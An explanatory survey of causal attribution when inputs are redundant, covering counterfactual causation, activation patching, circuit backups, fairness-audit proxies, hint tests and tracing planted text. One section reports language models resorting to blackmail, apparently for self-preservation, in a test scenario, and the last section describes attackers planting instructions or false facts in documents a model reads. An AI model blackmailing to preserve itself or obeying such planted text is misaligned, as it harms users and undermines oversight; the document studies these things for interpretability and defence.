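Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would break it. If both rocks hit at the same moment, the shattering is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock hits first and breaks the bottle, her throw preempts Billy's, which is a backup that would have broken the bottle otherwise.

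David Lewis's 1973 theory of causation starts from a test that *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies to neural networks. An event depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause and would not happen without it. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit at once, the bottle would still have broken with only one of the throws, so the shattering depends on neither. In a case of preemption, Suzy's rock hits first, but the shattering still doesn't depend on her throw because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

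Lewis also counted a chain of dependences as causation, but that doesn't help here. If Suzy's rock had missed, Billy's would have hit, so the last step in the chain isn't a dependence either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Lewis later revised the theory fairly radically in response to doubts about preemption.

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, test for dependence under changed circumstances, which they call contingencies. If Billy had not thrown, the shattering would have depended on Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. When the rocks hit together, Billy's throw is also a cause for the same reason.

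Under preemption, Billy's throw should not count. Halpern and Pearl's approach handles this with extra variables for whether each rock hits:

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \wedge \neg SH, \qquad BS = SH \vee BH.$$

Here $ST$ and $BT$ are Suzy's and Billy's throws, $SH$ and $BH$ are their hits, and $BS$ is the bottle shattering. To pass the test, Billy's throw must break the bottle when Suzy doesn't throw, even if we reset variables on its path to their actual values. Billy's rock didn't actually hit, so we can reset $BH$ to 0. The bottle then survives, so his throw fails the test.

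*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows only contingencies that hold variables at their actual values. If we hold Billy's miss fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't shatter, so her throw is a cause. No such contingency makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw.

The two definitions give different results when two rocks hit a bottle at the same time and either would have broken it. Under the 2015 version, the pair of throws is the cause, because both would have to change for the bottle to survive, and each throw is only "part of a cause". If it took both rocks to break the bottle, each throw would be a cause by itself. Under the earlier definition, each throw is a cause in both cases, so that definition doesn't distinguish OR (either rock is enough) from AND (both are needed).

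The lender's OR model can work in either of these ways. A program that combines district and income in one step resembles the simultaneous rocks, while one that checks income only when the district is 0 is a case of preemption. In the second program, let $B$ be 1 if the income check runs and finds a low income, so that $B = x_2 \wedge \neg x_1$ and the output is $x_1 \vee B$. For the refused applicant at (1,1), $B$ is 0. Holding $B$ at 0 and changing the district to 0 makes the program approve her, so the district caused the refusal and income did not. Queries can't distinguish the two programs, so an auditor would have to observe an intermediate value or hold it fixed.

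These verdicts depend on which variables the analyst includes. Halpern and Pearl consider this a feature, because people who disagree about causes can instead argue about which causal model describes the situation better. But the results can be uncomfortable. In one of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the train arrives. Flipping the switch is a cause of the arrival if each track has its own variable, but not if a single variable records which track the train took. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that counterfactual accounts give the wrong verdict on such switches because of the strategy they use to solve overdetermination and preemption. A model that could take a fact from either of two pages and reach the same answer has much the same structure as the railway.

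### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the earlier definition into a number. Let $k$ be the smallest number of other variables one has to change before the outcome depends on a given cause. The cause's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

and anything that is not a cause gets 0. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote has a responsibility of 1. If the result is 11–0, five other votes have to change before any one vote matters, so each has a responsibility of 1/6.

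For the applicant at (1,1), the OR model's refusal depends on the district only after income changes from 1 to 0. That is one change, so the district's responsibility is ½. Income's responsibility is also ½, for the same reason.

| Model | District's responsibility | Income's responsibility | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f = x_1$ | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| $f = x_2$ | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | (½, ½) |
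| OR | ½ | ½ | (½, ½) |
| AND | 1 | 1 | (½, ½) |

Unlike Shapley values, responsibility distinguishes OR from AND. It can also detect dependence that single removals miss. If a model refuses anyone with at least two of three warning marks, removing one mark from an applicant who has all three does not change the refusal, but each mark has a responsibility of ½. These add up to 1½, so responsibilities are not shares of the credit.

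The scores still become small when there are many copies. Ten copies joined by OR each get 1/10, which is also their Shapley value. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls the measure "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that $1/2^k$ sometimes fits intuition better, which would give each of the ten copies 1/512.

In the preemption case, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy's throw a responsibility of ½ and Billy's 0. The value of ½ depends on ruling out cases in which Billy throws accurately and still misses. If we allow such cases, we can hold Billy's miss at its actual value without changing anything else, and Suzy's responsibility rises to 1.

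Chockler and Halpern also define blame, which is roughly the responsibility someone should expect an action to have, given what they know. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one rifle has live bullets, but they don't know which. The marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. If all ten rifles had live bullets and any one shot were enough to kill, each marksman would have a responsibility of 1/10. Inspecting the rifles would identify the cause in the first case but add nothing in the second. Similarly, an auditor who thinks the lender's model is equally likely to be $x_1$ or $x_2$ would expect a responsibility of ½ for each input, which is also each input's actual responsibility if the model is OR.

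### Patching and freezing a model's internal state

A language model computes a set of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Someone with access to the model can save the activations and overwrite them during a run.

Activation patching takes activations from a run on one prompt and inserts them into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If inserting one component's activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Path patching sends the inserted activations to only one chosen component, and everything else receives the original ones.

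An auditor could use path patching on the document that gives 92 percent on both page 7 and page 34. The auditor would run a second version in which page 7 says 72 percent, then insert into the original run only what passes directly from page 7 to the answer. If the answer changed to 72, it would depend on page 7 through that route. Editing page 7 itself is a cruder test, because the contradiction between the pages can then affect how the model processes every later token.

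A second option is to freeze part of the model. To test whether Suzy's throw was a cause, Halpern holds Billy's miss at its actual value. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes the general method as fixing the variables off a causal path at their actual values. In a neural network, the auditor would remove one copy of a fact and hold components off its path at their original activations.

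Suppose pages 7 and 34 state the same fact, and the model used page 7 but would have used page 34 only if page 7 had been missing. If we remove page 7's contribution and freeze the rest of the model's activations, the model can't switch to page 34, so the answer changes. If the model had already taken the fact from both pages, and either was enough, the answer stays the same. Masking page 7 can't separate these cases, because the rest of the model recomputes its activations and can use page 34 instead.

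It is hard to know what to freeze. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds every cause under Halpern's 2015 definition, but demonstrates it on models with at most 15 variables. A language model has far more components, so an auditor has to choose a few paths to test.

### Blocking attention to one copy

A simpler intervention is to stop the answer from attending to one part of the prompt. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. On 250 pairs of yes-or-no questions, they stopped the position where the answer begins from attending to the question, the image or a random stretch as long as the question. They blocked this attention at all 36 layers and left every other connection intact.

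| Blocked connection | Change in accuracy, question before image | Change in accuracy, question after image |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to question | +0.004 | −0.056 |
| Answer to image | −0.096 | 0.000 |
| Answer to random stretch | +0.004 | −0.008 |

Accuracy without any blocking was 0.576 with the question first and 0.588 with the image first. The two large drops are statistically significant. They show that the model used those direct connections on some of the questions, though an average over 250 pairs can't show what it did on any particular question.

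The zeros are harder to interpret. When the image comes first, blocking the answer from attending to it changes nothing, but the model may still use the image. The question tokens come after the image and have already attended to it, so the answer can get information about the image from them. Abhinandan and colleagues point out that the question's content can also reach the answer through the tokens in between, so their test measures direct reading, not total access.

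A narrow block can miss a copy that the model read through one of these relays. To stop the relays, an auditor could block attention to the copy from every later token. But that has much the same effect as removing the copy from the prompt, and Allchin found that the two gave identical results in short texts. Like leave-one-out, a complete block can therefore miss a copy that the model read if the prompt contains another one the model can use instead.

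Following the relay link by link also doesn't show whether the answer depends on page 7. Mueller describes a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down the mountain, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an answer may depend on a token that depends on page 7, even though the answer would have been the same without page 7.

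Copies of the same text can also do different jobs, so a model may use both. Abhinandan and colleagues put the question both before and after the image. The first copy changed how the model encoded the image, and the second was next to the answer, where the model could read it easily. On Winoground, a test of matching images with captions, accuracy rose from 0.318 with only the later copy to 0.375 with both. Blocking direct attention from the answer to the first copy would not remove that copy's effect on the image tokens.

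### AND gates, OR gates and incomplete circuits

Researchers also use patching to find circuits, the sets of components and connections that perform a task. They can corrupt one component in a clean run to test whether it is necessary, or restore one in a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda call these methods noising and denoising. Suppose two components, A and B, are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

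| How the output combines A and B | Corrupt A in the clean run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Sum | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Corrupting A in a clean run changes the output if the output requires both A and B (AND), but not if either is enough (OR), because B is still intact. Restoring A in a corrupted run recovers the output under OR but not under AND, because B is still missing. These are the necessity and sufficiency tests for the district and income, applied to parts of the model instead of its inputs.

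In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that most methods for finding circuits corrupt clean runs, and show that this leaves out redundant parts. A circuit is faithful if it can do the model's task by itself, and complete if the model can't do the task without it. The smallest faithful circuit needs only one connection from each OR gate, but a complete one needs them all. A researcher who looks for a small, faithful circuit will therefore tend to discard the redundant connections.

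A greedy search tests connections one at a time and removes those that don't matter, so which ones it keeps can be arbitrary. In an OR gate, it removes the first connection it tests, because the other still works, and then has to keep the second. Methods that estimate the importance of every connection from a single pass through the intact model can miss both.

Chen, Yang and colleagues propose finding one circuit by corrupting clean runs and another by restoring corrupted ones. Connections that appear only in the first circuit belong to AND gates, those only in the second to OR gates, and those in both to sums. The two searches must be equally strict, or some sums get the wrong label. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates joined paths for different functions that the task required.

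Their analysis assumes that each gate connects directly to the output, and both tests can fail in more complicated arrangements. Suppose either of two copies can supply an answer, but reading each copy takes two components that both have to work. Corrupting any one of the four components changes nothing, because the model can still read the other copy. Restoring any one changes nothing either, because its partner is still corrupted. The auditor would have to patch components in pairs to find them.

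### Backups inside the model

Removing a component can also change what the remaining ones do. When other components make up for the loss, researchers call it self-repair. A standard example is GPT-2 small, an early language model, completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for producing the correct name, and earlier research identified eight backup heads that can make up for their loss.

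Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" was 2.57 on its internal scale, and that removing all three main heads changed it by only 0.28. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Mueller classes such backups as preemption, and in 2024 knew of no confirmed case in large language models of simultaneous overdetermination, where several components are active and any one of them would be enough.

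Gong and colleagues prove that tests of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Both can have the same activations and no effect when removed. Their method, CoAx, measures how much the effect of removing a component $u$ grows once a main set $S$ is gone:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ present}).$$

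Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output when we remove $u$. If the district is the main input and income is the candidate backup, the score is 1 for OR, 0 for the mean and −1 for AND. These scores are the interaction indices with the sign reversed.

On the GPT-2 task, CoAx distinguished the eight known backup heads from the model's other heads with an AUROC of 0.941. The best method using only the intact model reached 0.665. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the main heads reached 0.758, lower than CoAx because that measure also picks up heads that already mattered before the removal.

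To check whether any similar damage would expose the same backups, Gong and colleagues chose 16 other sets of three heads from 5,000 random ones, matched to the main heads on damage, change in output and depth. Removing those sets instead gave an AUROC of about 0.40. In a version of the freezing test, they also removed the main heads while keeping the outputs of the backups found by CoAx at their original values. The preference for the correct name fell sharply, which shows that the backups do take over when the main heads are removed.

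CoAx needs a known main set to start from, so it can't find backups to components that nobody has identified. Even on this well-studied task, the top of its ranking contained some false alarms, and its average precision, which penalises them, was 0.557. The evidence from other models is weaker. On eight of them, adding the heads CoAx selected gave more complete circuits than adding random heads, but a useful method should easily beat random choice.

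### Backup or counterweight?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the backup components that seem to step in were already active in the intact model, rather than dormant, and pushed against the answer. On their account, removing the main component weakens that opposition, which looks like a repair.

Measuring a component only before and after a removal can't decide this, because a switch and a gradual response can give the same two results. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the main signal in steps. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried 53 to 57 percent of the effect on the answer. They then set the signal in those neurons to different strengths, $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal value, 0 carries no information about true or false, and −1 is the value for the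 opposite answer. Their claim is that another component's contribution follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

A negative slope $\gamma$ indicates a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the main signal falls. The contribution of a dormant backup would instead stay flat until the signal had fallen far enough to switch it on.

Of the 81 downstream components examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two other strengths, with a median error within 9 percent of each component's range. On the GPT-2 naming task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

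This is good evidence against a simple switch for most of these components, but it doesn't show that all self-repair works this way. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well, and the straight line fails once the signal goes beyond −1. They also chose the 81 components because their weights promote or suppress words for true and false, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

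A dormant backup contributed nothing to the original answer, whereas a counterweight worked against it. CoAx can overlook a counterweight. Suppose a component lowers the preference for the right answer by 2 in the intact model and does nothing after the removal. It has made up for 2 units of the loss, but its CoAx score is negative because the size of its effect has shrunk from 2 to 0. To say what a backup did in the original run, an auditor has to measure its contribution there, including the sign.

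### Ideas that return in written reasoning

A language model's written reasoning can contain copies of the same idea. If someone deletes a sentence and lets the model continue, the model may restate that sentence's idea a few lines later. The final answer then stays the same even if the idea was essential.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in a test scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. For each of four models, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail. They had the model rewrite the reasoning from each sentence onward 100 times, and compared the outcomes when the new sentence had a different meaning. This basic measure gave similar scores to every type of sentence.

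They then introduced two measures that account for repetition. A sentence's resilience is the number of times one has to intervene before its content stops coming back. Its "counterfactual++" importance uses only the rewritten versions in which the idea never returns:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(\text{outcome} \mid \text{idea absent from sentence } i \text{ onwards}) \,\big\|\, p(\text{outcome} \mid \text{sentence } i \text{ present})\,\bigr].$$

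$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 if they are identical. The test is a form of joint removal, applied to copies that the model hasn't written yet.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as a claim that the model's survival takes precedence, disappeared after about one to four interventions and had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan for the blackmail were harder to remove and had more effect on the outcome. Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation statements are more like after-the-fact rationalisations than causes of the decision.

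The result for self-preservation is fairly convincing as a claim about the sentences but weaker as a claim about the motive, because the prompt still describes the situation and can influence the model without any such sentence. The measured importance of plans may come partly from selection. A model that is going to commit blackmail will usually write down a plan first, so keeping only the versions without a plan also selects those in which the model had already taken another course.

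Macar and colleagues describe the idea as absent from the entire reasoning, but their formula covers only sentence $i$ onwards. If an earlier sentence already stated the idea, that copy remains. An auditor would need to start from the first place where the idea appears. The method also uses numerical representations of sentences to test whether two of them mean the same thing, which could miss a loose paraphrase.

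Another of their experiments shows how information can remain in the text after its source is removed. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each one, a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first part of that reasoning and let it finish. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they supplied more of the reasoning, and the rise was usually gradual. No single sentence contained the hint, so an auditor looking for a copy to delete would not have found one.

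## Claims that a model did not rely on an input

People often argue that a model did not rely on an input because the input's attribution score is close to zero. This assumes that a score near zero means no reliance, which can be false when inputs are redundant. If a model computes the OR of several copies of an input, leave-one-out gives every copy a score of zero, although the output depends on at least one copy being present. If a model uses only one of two copies, the other gets a marginal Shapley value of zero, but the information it contains still reaches the output through the first.

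People often make this argument about protected attributes such as ethnicity, hints in a language model's prompt, and passages that may have caused a harmful answer. In each case, a result of zero supports a narrower claim than "the model did not rely on this input".

### Deleting a protected attribute

A lender that leaves ethnicity out of its model can still treat ethnic groups unequally. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) explains that this approach, known as fairness through unawareness, fails because other features still encode the omitted attribute. A name on a CV can reveal someone's gender, and so can a combination of features, such as the websites a person has visited. Ethnicity's attribution score in the lender's model is zero because the model has no such input, and it would be zero however well the remaining inputs predicted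 ethnicity.

Ceccon and colleagues measure the strength of proxies by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other features together, then computing the classifier's AUROC. This measure still detects a proxy when columns are redundant. If two columns each identify the group exactly, deleting one leaves the AUROC at 1. But the AUROC describes the data, so a high value doesn't show that a lender's model relies on a proxy. The model may ignore the columns that predict the protected attribute.

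A model can score zero and still produce very unequal outcomes. Suppose a lender codes a town's three districts as −1, 0 and 1. Everyone in the two outer districts belongs to a minority, and nobody in the centre does, so minority membership, $Z$, is the square of the district code, $X$. The lender's model refuses everyone in the eastern outer district.

| District | Code $X$ | Minority $Z = X^2$ | Share of applicants | Decision |
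|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | −1 | 1 | ¼ | Approve |
| Centre | 0 | 0 | ½ | Approve |
| East | 1 | 1 | ¼ | Refuse |

The model refuses half of the minority applicants and none of the others. It never reads $Z$, so even if the auditor adds $Z$ as a column, its baseline and marginal Shapley values are zero for every applicant. The correlation between $X$ and $Z$ is also exactly zero, because the west and the east cancel out. But the conditional Shapley value of $Z$ for a refused applicant is ⅛, because the chance of refusal is ¼ for applicants overall and ½ for minority applicants.

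Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes testing the explanations instead of the protected attribute's own score. The auditor trains a second model, the inspector, to predict group membership from the Shapley values of the lender's inputs. If the inspector does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the lender's model treats the groups differently. In the three-district town, the district's marginal Shapley value is ¾ for refused applicants and −¼ for everyone else. All the refused applicants belong to the minority, so the inspector can reach an AUROC of 0.75.

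The inspector can also detect a model that favours a group on one input and penalises it on another, leaving refusal rates equal. But it would also flag a model that used only declared income, if incomes differed between the groups. A positive result therefore shows that the inputs' contributions differ by group, but not that the model applies a different rule to each group.

### The fairness-audit theorem

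An auditor might instead look at the score of a suspected proxy. Caraker and colleagues consider an audit that compares a proxy, such as postcode, with a correlated input that is not a proxy, and reports reliance on the proxy if it has the higher score. Their fairness-audit theorem has two conditions. The correlation between the two inputs must exceed some threshold, and their average scores over training runs, $\mu_j$ and $\mu_k$, must be similar:

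$$|\mu_j-\mu_k| < \frac{z_\alpha\,\sigma_{jk}}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

Here $\sigma_{jk}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores, $M$ is the number of models in the audit, and $z_\alpha$ is a cut-off from a significance test. By the theorem, an audit of a single model flags the proxy with a probability of about ½, so audits of two independently trained models would disagree half the time. For three protected attributes, each with its own unstable proxy, the chance of getting all three right is one in eight, according to the paper.

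The second condition is too weak for this conclusion. With one model and a cut-off of 1.96, which the paper uses elsewhere, the condition allows the average scores to differ by almost two standard deviations. If the difference is normally distributed, the input with the higher average would then come first in up to 97.5 percent of training runs. The probability that a given input comes first is ½ only when the average scores are equal or nearly equal.

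Like the general ranking theorem, this result is about retraining. A new seed produces a new model, which may really rely on different inputs. This weakens Caraker and colleagues' interpretation that chance decides what an audit finds, whatever the model uses. For the deployed model, the more serious problem is that postcode may score low just because the model gets the same information from another column.

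### Which inputs contribute to a disparity

*Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover, 2022) attributes the difference in outcomes between groups, rather than the outcome itself. It measures this difference as the mutual information between the protected attribute $Z$ and the decision, and divides it between the inputs in two ways, both based on the Shapley value.

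The interventional method holds absent inputs at a constant and recalculates the disparity, so it requires access to the model. The other method needs only a record of inputs and decisions, and uses PID to measure the information about $Z$ that is redundant between the decision and a set of inputs. Dutta and colleagues call the result a "potential" contribution, because without access to the model nobody can check whether changing those inputs would change the disparity.

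Their examples concern university admissions. Let $Z$ and an applicant's ability, $U$, be independent coin tosses, each worth 0 or 1.

| Inputs | Decision | Disparity (bits) | Interventional contributions | Potential contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 = X_2 = Z+U$ | $X_1$ | ½ | ½ and 0 | ¼ and ¼ |
| $X_1 = Z+U$, $X_2 = U$ | $X_1 - X_2$ | 1 | ¾ and ¼ | ¾ and ¼ |
| $X_1 = Z$, $X_2 = U$ | 1 if exactly one input is 1 | 0 | ½ and −½ | 0 and 0 |

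In the first row, the inputs are exact copies and the model uses only $X_1$. The interventional value for $X_2$ is zero, which correctly describes this model. But if a university concluded from this that $X_2$ was harmless, dropped $X_1$ and retrained on $X_2$, the new model would have the same disparity. The potential contributions indicate this risk, but they also assign half the disparity to $X_2$, which the current model does not use.

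The second row shows that an input can affect the disparity even if it carries no information about the group. Ability is independent of $Z$, but subtracting ability from $X_1$ leaves exactly $Z$, which doubles the disparity.

In the third row, the university admits able applicants from one group and less able applicants from the other. Admission rates are equal, so there is no disparity to divide and both potential contributions are zero. Yet changing an applicant's group would reverse every decision. Ferrara's inspector would also miss this dependence on group if it used marginal or conditional Shapley values. Each input gets half the difference between the decision and its average, so the scores depend only on the decision, which is independent of the group. An auditor who can query the model would find the dependence by changing only $Z$.

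The record-based method is also useful when people as well as models make the decisions. The potential contributions add up to the whole disparity only if the decision has no unique information about $Z$ beyond what the inputs contain, so a shortfall suggests that something outside the recorded inputs, such as a staff member who met the applicant, introduced part of the disparity.

### Proxy capacity

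Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, presents a test for deciding which inputs count as proxies. Sharma works at the lender Upstart and wrote the paper in a personal capacity. A feature's proxy capacity is the extent to which one can recreate the protected attribute from it. The test looks for the most revealing value or range of values, and flags the feature if the share of group members there reaches a threshold $T$:

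$$\max_R \mathbb{P}(Z=1 \mid X\in R) \ge T.$$

Averages can miss such pockets. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants belong to a group, and 20 of those 500 are in a club with no members from outside the group. On average, the club column provides only 0.02 of a possible 1 bit of information about group membership. But it identifies those 20 people as group members with certainty, and a flexible model could use it to treat them differently.

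A fixed threshold would be harder to reach for small groups. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of the evidence, $B$, which is how many times more common the revealing values are among members than among non-members. If the group's share of the population is $\pi$, the threshold is

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}.$$

With $B = 19$, the test flags a feature at 95 percent membership when the group is half the population, and at 37 percent when the group is 3 percent of it. A fixed threshold of 95 percent would require roughly 32 times as strong evidence for the smaller group as for the larger one.

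The user has to choose $B$ and the smallest range to test. If the ranges are too small, some will consist mostly of group members by chance. Lenders rarely know applicants' ethnicity and usually estimate it. This makes pockets look less concentrated than they are, so Sharma suggests lowering the threshold.

The test examines one feature at a time. If group membership depends on whether two columns differ, each column may seem unrelated to the group on its own, even though the two together reveal it completely. Ceccon and colleagues' classifier could detect this combination. Neither method shows what a lender's model does with the information, because both would give the same result even if the model ignored every proxy.

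For the town with three districts, an auditor could report that the model has no field for ethnicity, that changing a recorded ethnicity would not affect the output, and that the district code identifies the minority exactly. The report should also include the refusal rates, 50 percent and 0 percent. The zero score supports only the statement about changing the recorded ethnicity.

### Legal duties to explain

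US lenders that refuse credit must state their principal reasons, which must relate to factors they actually considered or scored. Retraining a model can change the stated reasons. Caraker and colleagues ran a simulation that varied the correlation between two inputs. The reason changed between models for 20 percent of refusals at a correlation of 0.3, for none at 0.5 to 0.7, and for 28 percent at 0.9. They attribute the dip to the difference in importance between the inputs, which was large enough at moderate correlations to keep their order stable.

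They recommend averaging scores over 25 models and, if income and the debt-to-income ratio are tied, telling the applicant that the two are "jointly the primary risk factors". This wording would stay the same across retrainings. But if the deployed model reads only income, the letter would name a factor that the lender never scored. The lender needs to test its own model before it names one factor or both.

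Article 13 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to warn of foreseeable circumstances that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Caraker and colleagues argue that these circumstances include the unreliability of SHAP-based proxy audits when inputs are correlated. Their interpretation is reasonable, but it does not come from a regulator.

The duty does not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

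### Hints that agree with the model

Researchers often plant a hint in a prompt to test whether a language model can explain its own answers. For example, they might add that a professor thinks the answer is B. They count the hint as influential if the model answers B with the hint and something else without it, and as having no influence if the model answers B either way.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to evaluate models trained on data from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). CHIVE looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses to prompts that mostly come from real conversations. It then edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. For example, the model Gemma misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed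 the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour, then tested them on hints, which the training had not included. Some hints gave a user's opinion about who was at fault in a personal dispute, and others pointed to one option in an exam question. For each hint, the researchers collected ten responses with the hint in the prompt and ten without it. They kept only cases where the model agreed with the hint in at least 60 percent of the responses to prompts that included it.

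A hint counted as decisive if it raised the rate of the matching answer by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it changed the rate by at most 15 points. The researchers excluded hints with effects in between. In both cases the model's answer matched the hint, so a model couldn't distinguish them just by noticing the match. The table shows how often each model said that removing the hint would change the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 made the same prediction about the other models from the transcript alone.

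| Model making the prediction | Opinion, decisive | Opinion, no difference | Exam, decisive | Exam, no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

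Training helped, but the larger model still missed most of the decisive hints. The labels are appropriate because the question was whether the answer would change.

They are less appropriate for another test, in which the researchers asked "why did you answer X?" and marked an explanation correct if it credited the hint when, and only when, the hint was decisive. Opus credited the user's opinion in every personal dispute, so it scored exactly 50 percent. Some of the explanations marked wrong may have been right. If a user says the poster is not at fault, and the model would have reached the same view anyway, the opinion was unnecessary, but the model may still have used it.

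The ambiguity is the same as when a model remembers a fact that is also in a document. If the answer is still B without the hint, the model may have ignored the hint, or the hint and its own judgement may each have been enough alone. The ambiguity is worse when the model already answers B most of the time without the hint. If it does so in 90 percent of responses, no hint can raise the rate by more than 10 points, so even a very persuasive one would count as making no difference.

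An auditor could learn more by pointing the hint at another answer. If the model switches to C when the professor favours C, the hint can outweigh the model's own judgement on that question, so the auditor can't safely say that the model ignored the hint when the professor favoured B. This test is imperfect, because a model may react differently to an implausible hint. Karvonen and colleagues already had disputes with the user's opinion in both directions, which would suit this test. Without it, the zero shows only that removing the hint did not noticeably change how often the model gave this answer.

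CHIVE also includes an example of models reading too much into the absence of evidence. Karvonen and colleagues asked Opus to predict the effects of edits with the help of three tools that describe a model's internal activations. None improved its predictions. Its AUROC was 0.814 with only the transcript and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool.

The tools did change some predictions, usually towards "this edit will have no effect". With one tool, which describes activations in ordinary sentences, Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that changed the behaviour. The causal link appeared explicitly in that tool's descriptions for only 0.6 percent of those edits. In one case, Gemma had turned a headline about an actor who "gave the crew more than expected" into a story about charity. The tool's description of the word "crew" didn't mention charity, so the predictor treated the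 word as unimportant. But replacing "crew" with "fans" removed the charity story.

### Tracing a harmful answer to planted text

Language models often answer from documents that other people can edit, and an attacker may plant text there to produce a particular answer. An investigator who has the harmful answer then wants to find the planted text. Attackers often plant several passages with the same content, and any one of them may be enough to produce the answer. Removing one passage at a time (leave-one-out) can therefore give every planted passage a score near zero.

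In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on such documents. With five planted passages, only 17 to 34 percent of the five passages that leave-one-out ranked highest were planted, depending on the dataset. Showing the model one passage at a time, which tests sufficiency, raised this to between 75 and 98 percent and took a few seconds instead of up to several minutes.

The paper's own method, TracLLM, divides the text into groups of passages, scores each group, keeps the best-scoring groups and splits them in half. It repeats this until single passages remain. TracLLM runs the search three times with different scores: the effect of removing a group, the effect of showing it alone, and a modified Shapley value. The modified value averages only the largest fifth of a group's contributions across the sampled orders, rather than all of them. Each passage's final score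 is the highest of the three it receives.

This change helps with copies by raising their scores. If any one of $k$ passages is enough, each has a Shapley value of $1/k$, because it contributes only when it comes first. Over many orders, the largest fifth of its contributions average 1 for up to five copies and $5/k$ for more. With five copies, each scores 1 instead of 0.2, and with ten, each scores 0.5 instead of 0.1.

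The next table shows TracLLM's results as the number of planted passages grows. TracLLM always reported five passages. Precision is the share of those five that were planted, and recall is the share of planted passages that were among the five.

| Planted per document | Instructions: precision | Instructions: recall | False facts: precision | False facts: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
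| 3 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

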